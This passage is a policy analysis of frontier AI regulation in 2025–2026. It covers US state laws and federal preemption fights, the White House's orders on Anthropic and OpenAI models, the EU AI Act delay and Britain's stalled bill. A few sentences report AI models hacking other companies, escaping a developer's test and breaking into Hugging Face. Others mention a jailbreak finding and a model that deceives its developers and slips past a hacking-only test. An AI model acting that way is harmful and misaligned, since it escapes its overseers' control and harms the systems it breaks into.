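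Bores and colleagues, who sponsored the state laws, are also appealing to the companies' sense of responsibility because they think AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. They do not want the agreement to replace legislation. Published frameworks and incident reports under their laws would help outsiders notice if a company was breaking the agreement. But none of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop more capable models, and a state acting alone would struggle to impose such a limit.

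### Attempts to override the states

The states could legislate because Congress had not stopped them, though Republican leaders tried to do so twice in 2025. In May, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas wrote a milder version that would have withheld certain federal funds from states that regulated AI. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that state lawmakers, attorneys general and consumer advocates still opposed it.

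Some opponents were Republicans from Cruz's own state, Texas, which had just passed an AI law. State senator Angela Paxton called his proposal "federal overreach", according to The Texas Tribune's *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, then changed her mind. She argued that Congress should not block state protections before passing federal ones. She introduced the amendment that the Senate adopted by 99 votes to 1 that July.

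Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state ones (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On December 2, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said he was still looking for others (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress*).

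Nine days later Trump signed an executive order instead. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws* argues that threatening state laws before Congress has replaced them leaves gaps in protection and still burdens companies, which don't know which rules will survive. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later despite the threat.

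In March 2026, the administration argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws against fraud and their power to decide where data centres go. The interstate argument is a reasonable case for a federal rule, since a model trained in California can do harm in Ohio, but the administration was mainly asking for the removal of state rules.

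### What an override can buy

Suppose three states have different AI laws, and complying with each costs a developer $10 million a year. Congress proposes to replace them with a single federal law that is twice as strict and costs $20 million a year to comply with. The developer would save $10 million a year and the public would get a stricter rule that covers the whole country, so both sides might accept preemption of the state laws in exchange for a national one.

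Now suppose Congress overrides the state laws without replacing them. The developer saves $30 million and the public loses all its protection. A company that cares only about cost would always prefer this, so it has no reason to accept the first deal until it believes Congress will not pass the second. The defeats of 2025 may have helped convince companies of this. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* concluded that preemption without a meaningful federal standard had failed twice and was politically hopeless.

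The more alike the state laws are, the less a developer gains from this bargain. If the New York and Illinois laws were so similar to California's that each added only $1 million in compliance costs, the three together would cost $12 million, and the developer would rather keep them than accept a $20 million federal law. By copying SB 53, Hochul made the RAISE Act easier to defend against complaints about a patchwork of state laws, but she also gave companies less reason to accept a federal law instead. The Illinois audit gives them more reason to accept one, as does the prospect of stricter laws in other states, which is probably what companies fear most.

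If Congress overrides state AI laws in exchange for a good federal law, and a future administration stops enforcing that law, states may no longer have the power to step in. Advocates can reduce this risk by pushing for a federal law that state attorneys general can enforce, an expiry date on the override, or federal standards that states may exceed.

### The Obernolte and Trahan bills

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. In June 2026 he and Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years in return for federal duties on frontier developers. Industry, civil society and labour groups objected to it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. One law the draft would have overridden was a California requirement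 to publish summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophic risk.

The White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). LawAI, a legal research institute, described the House draft bill as a true compromise that everyone dislikes. It recommended against passing the draft as written, but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

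The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, moved in that direction. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would override state rules only on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the bill is aimed at, although it says the bill would forbid "new substantive obligations", which might seem to spare laws already in force. It mentions no expiry date, so the override had become narrower but might be permanent.

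In exchange, the bill would provide things that no state law does. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. State attorneys general could enforce the bill's audit and reporting duties. The bill also has a revenue threshold of only $50 million for developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It would therefore cover a well-funded company with few customers that falls below the $500 million threshold in California and New York.

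On paper this is a fair trade, and much better than the moratorium. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, admitted it was not perfect but wanted one that could "actually pass this Congress and get signed into law", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

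LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on July 23. It had not received a vote by early December. After the November elections, Trahan outlined a revision that would let stricter state laws stand, put independent evaluators inside the largest companies, make developers report near misses, and let the government order specific fixes. She wrote that the July bill's requirements had once felt like the best Democrats could hope for from a Republican Congress but were now "table stakes".

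Her change of position suggests that she had agreed to preemption to win Republican votes and no longer expected to need them in the House. She may have to agree to it again to get a bill through the Senate and past Trump, who has wanted to get rid of state AI laws since before two of the three were enacted.

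## Why did a White House opposed to AI regulation begin to intervene?

While President Trump was trying to get rid of state AI laws, his administration began deciding which AI models Americans could use. Little in JD Vance's speech at the Paris summit on February 11, 2025 suggested this would happen. The vice president said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and that people at such conferences were often "too risk-averse" (The Spectator, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*). He also warned that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). Sixteen months later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models.

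### The steps of 2026

| Date | Step | Legal power | What companies had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | None | Nothing, since this was Anthropic's own choice |
| June 2 | Executive order on early government access | The president's authority over federal agencies | Nothing, though they could offer up to 30 days' access |
| June 12 to 30 | Directive against Anthropic | Export controls | Cut off every foreign national |
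| June 26 to July 8 | Limited launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | None made public | Nothing formally, but OpenAI did as officials asked |
| September 29 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | None | Keep their promises, with no penalty for breaking them |
| December 3 | Deadlines for the accord | None | Meet the dates they had agreed to, again with no penalty |

The June order nearly came out in May in a stronger form. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, writes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days,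 according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Next Web reported that Trump signed a version with 30 days, in private and without the usual livestream.

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test of a model's hacking ability to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then let the government use the model for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partner" does. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no date by which the public must get the model, although some news reports described the arrangement as a review before public release. The order cites no statute, and without one the president could not lawfully have made the review compulsory. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump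 Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stressed that the order created no licensing requirement.

Ten days later the government issued a binding order. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5, a model the company had just launched, or the related Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not quickly work out which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the models returned the next day.

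Export controls can apply to people inside the United States because American rules treat sharing controlled technology with most foreigners there as an export. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the stated concern as "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase closely follows the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so that law is the most likely legal basis for the directive. But the government never published the directive, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* had to rely on Anthropic's description of it.

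The September 29 accord needed no legal power because it consists of promises. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, and to try to stop their models from hacking into other systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The December deadlines made these promises only slightly more definite. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date was set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore hire an auditor on December 31 and meet every deadline before the auditor examined any models.

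Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that administration officials think the arrangement is stricter than it looks, because outside audits and direct reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. A company that falsely told investors it had received a clean audit could face lawsuits. But those lawsuits would punish it for misleading investors, so a company that honestly reported weak controls would have much less to fear.

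### Hacking, and the officials who worried about it

Mythos best explains why the administration moved when it did. Its hacking ability triggered the June order, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order's content also fits this explanation, since nearly all of it concerns cybersecurity. It set up a clearinghouse for companies and the government to find and repair software flaws, and promised better defensive tools for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. If the administration had mainly wanted to calm voters, it would probably have said more about jobs or children.

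But fear of hacking explains the later steps less well. According to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks*, five Democratic senators complained in August that the concern behind the June directive, which officials had at first kept secret, was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding". A jailbreak is a trick for getting past a model's safeguards. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and the senators thought the administration's response was too passive. If officials had responded only to the size of the hacking threat, the break-in should have alarmed them at least as much as the jailbreak. Officials may have lacked a suitable tool, though, because export controls can stop foreigners from using a model but are little help when a model escapes from its developer's test.

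National security officials only partly took over AI policy. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, encouraged some oversight behind the scenes, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael were wary of it. Bessent's department got the lead role in the new clearinghouse, which CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* takes as a sign of how much the administration cared about protecting banks. The departments of Defense and Homeland Security, which have much more cybersecurity expertise than Treasury, were only to be consulted. The NSA director gained the power to designate models, but that isn't evidence of who argued for intervention.

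Observers disagreed about how much the order had changed. CSIS thought it showed that "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible, were still in charge. A forum post called *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* described it as compulsory licensing in all but name. These readings differ mainly because the first is based on the order's wording and the second on the expectation that companies will feel they have no choice.

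### What lobbying changed

Company lobbying clearly changed the June order. The cancelled ceremony and the cut from 90 days to 30 are good evidence that technology leaders could weaken a measure they disliked, but they do little to show that the industry wanted the government to intervene at all.

The largest AI companies may have wanted the government to intervene. Just Security's article on the "chokepoint state" argues that leading developers gain from a system in which they and the government jointly choose the "trusted partners" who get new models early. Smaller competitors would struggle to join such a system. Sam Altman said the order "gets the balance right", and an OpenAI executive told Politico that the company would push for compulsory evaluations.

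Later events make it hard to believe that the companies were in control. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, Altman called it "bad news", and RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default". Greg Brockman and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, but the money did not keep the government away from OpenAI's releases, if that was what they expected. By late June some people in the industry were even wishing for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

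### Voters and the midterms

The case for an electoral motive is strongest for the accord, which Trump signed five weeks before the midterms. A Reuters/Ipsos poll earlier that month had found that 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump then took reporters' questions for about half an hour on the White House driveway, with the chief executives standing behind him. He could have obtained the companies' promises in private, which suggests that he also wanted voters to see them.

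But Trump used the same appearance to defend the rapid building of data centres, probably the most unpopular thing about the industry. He may have believed in data centres, or thought he could change voters' minds. He also had reason to act even without an election, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their AI agents had hacked other companies. The deadlines came a month after his party had lost Congress, and might have been meant to show the incoming Democrats that voluntary rules were working. But the accord's task force was also due to finish its work around the end of January, and nobody has published evidence of either motive.

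### The quarrel with Anthropic

The administration had been fighting Anthropic for months before the June directive. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models without restriction for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. In March the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The government also ordered agencies to stop using its technology, but a court temporarily blocked both measures.

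A contributor to Transformer therefore suspected that officials "were not that seriously spooked" by Fable 5 and were using the law to hurt a company they disliked. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treated the launch of GPT-5.6 as a test, because limits on OpenAI's model too would mean the government had not singled out Anthropic. The government did limit GPT-5.6, and Curi later reported that Google's top model had also gone through the Commerce Department's review.

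The later cases show that the policy became general, but not that officials were impartial when they began it. Anthropic received an order and lost two models it had already released, whereas OpenAI received a request and had to postpone a wide launch by 12 days. OpenAI may also have agreed so readily because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress, which is very critical of Trump, concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. To determine whether it was legitimate, outsiders would need to know what the flaw was, whether rival models had it too, and what Anthropic agreed to during 18 days of private talks. The government has published none of this, and much of what is known about the directive comes from Anthropic, which has reason to describe the flaw as minor.

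### Strong without a statute

Congress has passed no law that lets officials approve or block AI models. The government could nevertheless stop two companies' releases within two weeks, because a company that thinks an order is illegal still has to decide whether it can withstand a fight with the government.

Suppose a developer has 120 days after a release to earn back its costs before competitors catch up, roughly the few months that Dean Ball described. An 18-day suspension would use up 15 percent of that time, and a 60-day lawsuit would use up half, even if the company won. Suing over export controls is even less attractive because the 2018 act exempts those decisions from the usual public-comment procedures and most ordinary court review.

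The government is also a customer, and Tillipman argues that it can use its contracts to turn a voluntary review into a practical requirement. An agency buying a chatbot could first award extra points to models that had been through the review, and later refuse to consider any others. A contractor that builds its software on someone else's model might then demand that the developer put the model through the review, so the pressure would reach companies that never signed a government contract. FedRAMP, a federal scheme for checking the security of cloud services, developed in a similar way. It began as guidance and became a practical condition of selling to agencies, and Congress later wrote it into law. Tillipman predicted in June that frontier AI would follow the same path. Her precedents make this plausible but don't prove it.

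The directive covered only foreigners, but it accidentally became a general shutdown because Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the same order will not affect American users. Officials who wanted to cut off everyone would need some other power.

### Why companies could not predict it

Developers cannot look up the rules because the administration reportedly refused to publish its voluntary framework after finishing it in early August, despite a request from a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare analysis from that October, Conner (2026) noted that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a good deal to Britain because its AI Security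 Institute depends on companies letting it test their models.

Adam Conner, who wrote that analysis, had made the fuller argument in August for the Center for American Progress. He thinks the steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single one created it, because officials now set the standards, help choose who gets a model early, and decide when the public may have it. Some opponents of heavy regulation agree. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball works, called the order a "de facto involuntary" licensing system and treated the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

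"De facto licensing" is a fair description of what happened to GPT-5.6. But a company applying for an ordinary license can read the criteria, find out when a decision is due, and appeal a refusal. Tillipman observes that the June order gives developers no enforceable right to any of these. Without them, developers have reason to be more careful but can't tell how careful they need to be, and a developer that had quarrelled with the government would suspect retaliation whenever it intervened.

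That suspicion is harmful even when officials act in good faith. Conner warns that a president could secretly let one political party use a powerful model before an election while refusing it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but under a secret framework outsiders could not rule it out.

The five senators, including Mark Warner, were more worried about China. They called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and argued that customers would turn to Chinese models if American ones might become unavailable overnight. This is plausible, but their evidence is thin. They pointed out that one Chinese lab's share price had nearly doubled while the controls on Anthropic were in force, but the rise could have had many causes. They also mentioned that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate its break-in. Safeguards had made American models unhelpful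 for that work, but those safeguards may have had little to do with the government.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer who saw the NSA's test questions could train a model to fail them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a threshold of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Conner wants Congress to give the government an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day orders are an attempt at something similar.

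A published threshold can change every few months, so the risk that rules will go out of date is no reason to hide the current one. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, would raise that risk as an objection. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to regulate as if knowledge about AI were static.

### Acting on a threat without accepting the cause

Vance's position in Paris was less absolute than his most quoted lines suggest. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reports that he also said his position did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". An official who thinks the "AI safety" movement exaggerates distant dangers can still believe that a particular model could break into a bank's computers, and can act on that threat without changing his mind about the movement. Whittlestone had named national security as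 one of the goals that AI safety policies could also serve.

Security concerns even led the administration towards the problem of losing control of AI, which it had been reluctant to discuss. The December commitments, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post, include controls to "monitor the alignment of models" so that they do not get into other systems "in unexpected ways". Alignment means that a model behaves as its developers intend, so a model that breaks into systems against their wishes is out of their control. By treating this risk as a matter of computer security, the White House had accepted a small part of the AI safety agenda.

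The White House's intervention was limited. The companies can still abandon their December commitments without a legal penalty. The June order's classified test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its own developers could avoid being designated a covered frontier model.

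## Will governments keep AI rules once they have adopted them?

A future president could cancel the June 2026 order on frontier models with a signature. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's order on AI that way on the day he returned to office. A company deciding how much to spend on obeying a rule therefore has to guess how long the rule will last.

### Houses on a flood plain

A government has a commitment problem when it struggles to make others believe a promise that it will later have reason to break. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained this problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped win them a Nobel Prize in economics. Suppose a government wants to keep houses off a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. People would build elsewhere if they believed this. But they can work out that once enough houses are standing,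 the government would rather build a dam than let them flood. So they build on the flood plain, and the government pays for the dam.

An AI rule with a distant start date can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer can prepare gradually for $10 million, or wait until the rule is certain and prepare in a rush for $25 million. If it thinks the rule has a 30 percent chance of taking effect, waiting costs $7.5 million on average, so it waits. It would prepare early only if it thought the chance was above 40 percent. Such doubts can make the rule less likely to take effect, because if most developers wait, hardly anyone is ready when the date arrives. Opponents can then call the rule unworkable, and the government may postpone it rather than punish a whole industry.

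Some governments manage to bind themselves. In *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (1994), Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Britain, Chile, Jamaica and the Philippines. A telephone company can't take its cables back once it has buried them, so a government is tempted to force its prices down. Levy and Spiller found that companies invested when the regulator's discretion was limited, the limits were hard to change, and courts or similar bodies enforced them. British governments can change almost any law if they have a majority in Parliament, so Britain put the limits in the company's licence. The regulator could amend the licence only with the company's consent or after an inquiry by a separate competition body. Levy and Spiller warned that such commitments can make regulation inflexible.

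Telephone companies feared that the government would become harsher, and they could go to court if it did. A developer that spends money on safety fears instead that the government will become more lenient, since its careless rivals will then have saved that money. The developer has no licence or contract that entitles it to strict rules for everyone else.

### An order that lasted 448 days

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the government about their training runs, security and safety tests. In July 2024, the Republican platform promised to repeal the order. In September, the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have required quarterly reports. Based on the election polls that autumn, a company could reasonably have put the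 regulation's chances at about even. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and the department never completed the regulation. Congress did not vote on the order or its revocation.

Parts of Biden's policy survived outside his order. CSIS traces the high computing thresholds in state bills such as SB 53 to that order. Trump could cancel the duty to report in a day, but he could not cancel the threshold in California's law. The government's AI Safety Institute also survived, under the name CAISI.

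### The EU postpones half of its law

The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. One part covers general-purpose models, including all frontier models. Another covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or controlling medical devices. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules on high-risk uses but kept to its timetable for general-purpose models.

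The pressure had begun a year earlier. In June 2025 Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Then 46 executives, from companies including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both parts of the law. The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* reports their argument that complex regulation endangered Europe's AI companies and made it harder for other industries to use AI at the scale needed to compete globally.

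The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, refused to pause the AI Act. "There is no stop the clock," its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on July 4, according to the transcript of the Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). When a journalist pointed out that the technical standards that companies needed for the high-risk rules would not be finished until the following summer, Regnier replied that they "will be ready when they will be ready". In September another official ruled out "an overall moratorium", according to Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025). Eight weeks later, on November 19, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

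This was not an overall moratorium, so the September statement was accurate. But a company that had believed the July statement and hurried to be ready by August 2026 had spent money that competitors who doubted the statement could put off spending for another year or more.

The proposal was called the "digital omnibus" on AI because it changed many provisions at once. The European Parliament approved the final version on June 16, 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member governments, approved it on June 29. The law took effect on July 27, six days before many of the high-risk rules would have applied.

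| Rule | Original start | Start after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | Not in the original law | December 2, 2026 |

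The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the official reasons for allowing companies more time. Standards and guidance were late, countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, and compliance had become more expensive than expected. The Chinese business news service Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was the previous August. The governments were therefore giving companies more time partly because they had missed their own deadlines.

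They also wanted to simplify EU rules more broadly. In its announcement, the Council traces the omnibus to two reports on Europe's economy, by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi, and to a 2024 call by EU leaders for a "simplification revolution". Industry groups mostly welcomed the proposal, while consumer and digital rights groups objected to the delay and to weaker duties, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the changes were "technical in nature". It estimated that they would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, or about one euro per EU resident.

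More than half of that saving was to come from ending companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. Parliament and the Council restored the duty in a weaker form, so companies must support their employees' learning but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The Commission had also wanted to end registration for systems whose makers judged them not high-risk after all, but legislators kept a simpler form of registration. They also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and told the Commission to add matching safety requirements to the machinery rules.

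The rules on frontier models survived almost unchanged. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

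These rules survived even though the executives had asked for a pause on them too. They were already in force when the Commission wrote its proposal, and most leading developers had signed a code of practice explaining how to comply. Enforcing them also required one office in Brussels rather than authorities in 27 countries. Nobody has shown which of these factors was decisive, but together they suggest that a rule is more likely to survive once companies have begun to follow it.

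### Britain's missing bill

Britain has never passed a law on frontier AI, so it has none to repeal. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new Labour government's legislative plans, repeated the party's manifesto promise of binding rules but did not list a bill. By September, press reports said a bill was expected to make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024). In November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would legislate within the next year.

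The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had postponed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that they had delayed it by at least another year to prepare a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The government still had no bill in December 2026. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree on principles first, through the compact he had proposed, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September.

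Ministers had some reason to take their time in 2024, when the Tony Blair Institute advised them not to rush because researchers did not yet know how to evaluate models well. But making the voluntary commitments binding would have been a modest step, and the reasons for not taking it kept changing. A government that delays a promised bill also doesn't have to defend the delay in a vote, whereas the EU had to defend the omnibus and any American president would have to defend revoking an order.

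### What might make a rule last?

Passing a statute is the most obvious protection, since a repeal has to pass the same veto points as the original law. Trump could revoke Biden's order with a signature, but he would need Congress to repeal the FRONTIER Act if it passed. A statute is less protection in Britain, where a government with a majority controls most of the veto points. It isn't permanent in the EU either, where the omnibus went from Commission proposal to signature in less than eight months. The drawback of a statute is that its mistakes are as hard to remove as its good provisions.

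A legislature can limit that drawback by putting the main duty in the statute and letting officials adjust the details. The Tony Blair Institute recommended this for thresholds, testing methods and reporting formats. For example, a statute could require developers of the most capable models to report incidents, while an agency updated the definition of "most capable". However, a government that opposed the rule could then raise the threshold until no model qualified, without asking the legislature to repeal anything.

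An independent agency would make it harder for a government to abandon its AI rules, because ministers could not tell the agency what to decide. The EU's AI Office lacks this protection, since it belongs to the Commission, which proposed postponing part of the law. Governments can also fail to deliver the independence they promise. According to the Tony Blair Institute, Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was supposed to become independent but never did, which made it less effective. The drawback of real independence is that voters have little recourse if the agency keeps acting on an outdated idea of the danger.

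Rules can also gain defenders by creating work. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) followed major American reforms after Congress passed them. Airline deregulation lasted partly because it changed the industry so much that companies built their businesses around it. The 1986 tax reform, which closed loopholes in return for lower rates, left no such group to defend it, and later Congresses put many loopholes back. An annual audit like the one in Illinois could create a profession with an interest in keeping the law. Europe had hardly begun to create such a profession for high-risk AI by 2026, because countries had been slow to approve the bodies that would check these systems. But auditors would also defend a useless audit, making it harder for a legislature to replace it with something better.

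Fixed review dates leave governments more flexibility. Legislators promise to reconsider a rule after, say, three years, which gives critics a better time to object than the month before the rule takes effect. The rule stays in force unless the review leads to a change. Companies may still put off expensive preparations until they know the outcome of the review.

A sunset clause goes further, because the rule expires unless legislators renew it. Opponents can then block renewal using the same veto points that would protect an ordinary statute from repeal. In 1994 the US House of Representatives passed a ban on certain semi-automatic weapons by 216 votes to 214. The ban became law with a ten-year limit, and it expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. By contrast, Congress made most of the expiring surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act permanent in 2006. Security agencies wanted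 to keep those powers and could tell Congress what they would lose. A rule on testing AI models with a sunset clause would need a similarly influential defender by its expiry date.

When the margin is as narrow as two votes, though, an expiry date can decide whether a law passes. Sceptics who share Dean Ball's fear of locking in a bad rule have less to fear from one that lasts five years. It makes sense to put an expiry date on the provisions they distrust most, such as a power to block releases, and to make incident reporting permanent. Legislators could then use the reports to judge what the temporary power had achieved when deciding whether to renew it.

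### Europe's discarded if-then rule

The Commission's first version of the omnibus contained an if-then rule. Once the Commission had confirmed that standards or similar tools were available, companies would have had six months to bring stand-alone systems into compliance and 12 months for products. If the tools were late, the rules would have started anyway, in December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for products.

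Parliament and the Council kept only these final dates. Niestadt notes that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, had asked for fixed dates too. The change might delay the rules and could not bring them forward, but it gave companies a date they could plan for.

The discarded version would also have given companies a reason to delay. Their experts help to write technical standards, and finishing a standard would have triggered a duty. The Commission would then have had to confirm that the condition was met while it was under pressure to wait. A frontier AI rule triggered by a model's dangerous abilities would face both problems if the developer ran the tests and a minister decided what the results meant. Independent testers and an automatic start would help, but legislators would have committed themselves to a response years in advance, and might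 find that they had chosen the wrong ability to measure or the wrong remedy.

### Revision or retreat?

Changing a rule can be good policy. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators had to add the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. A government bound to the 2021 text would have had a durable law with few rules for frontier AI. Daniel Schnurr of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, considered the longer timetable for high-risk rules reasonable. Others thought the EU had revised too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus delayed the requirements without fixing this.

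Governments usually describe a retreat from their rules as a revision, so a more useful test is whether the stated reason for the change is temporary. The EU said it needed time for standards, guidance and national authorities, and anyone can check whether these are in place before December 2027. Guidance for makers of regulated products, for example, is due by August 1, 2027. If the EU postpones the rules again when these are ready, it is retreating, but if they are late, companies will have good reason to doubt the next date too.

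Companies already have some reason to doubt that the AI Act will stay as it is. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) calls on legislators to use the delay to assess whether the Act works and where to improve it. The Commission is also reviewing the combined effect of all its digital laws. A company that expects further cuts may decide to wait, as the developer in the invented example did.

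Another sign is whether something replaces the protection that a government removes. Moving machinery to its own safety law is a revision if the matching requirements arrive by August 2028, as the omnibus requires. Weakening the duty to train staff was a small retreat, because nothing of equal force replaced it. The omnibus also made the law stricter in places, by banning sexual deepfakes and giving the AI Office more power over systems built on general-purpose models. A government abandoning regulation would be unlikely to do that. Trump's revocation of Biden's order was plainly a retreat from the reporting duty, though he had promised voters he would revoke it. His administration created nothing comparable until Mythos alarmed it 15 months later, and even then it made early access voluntary.

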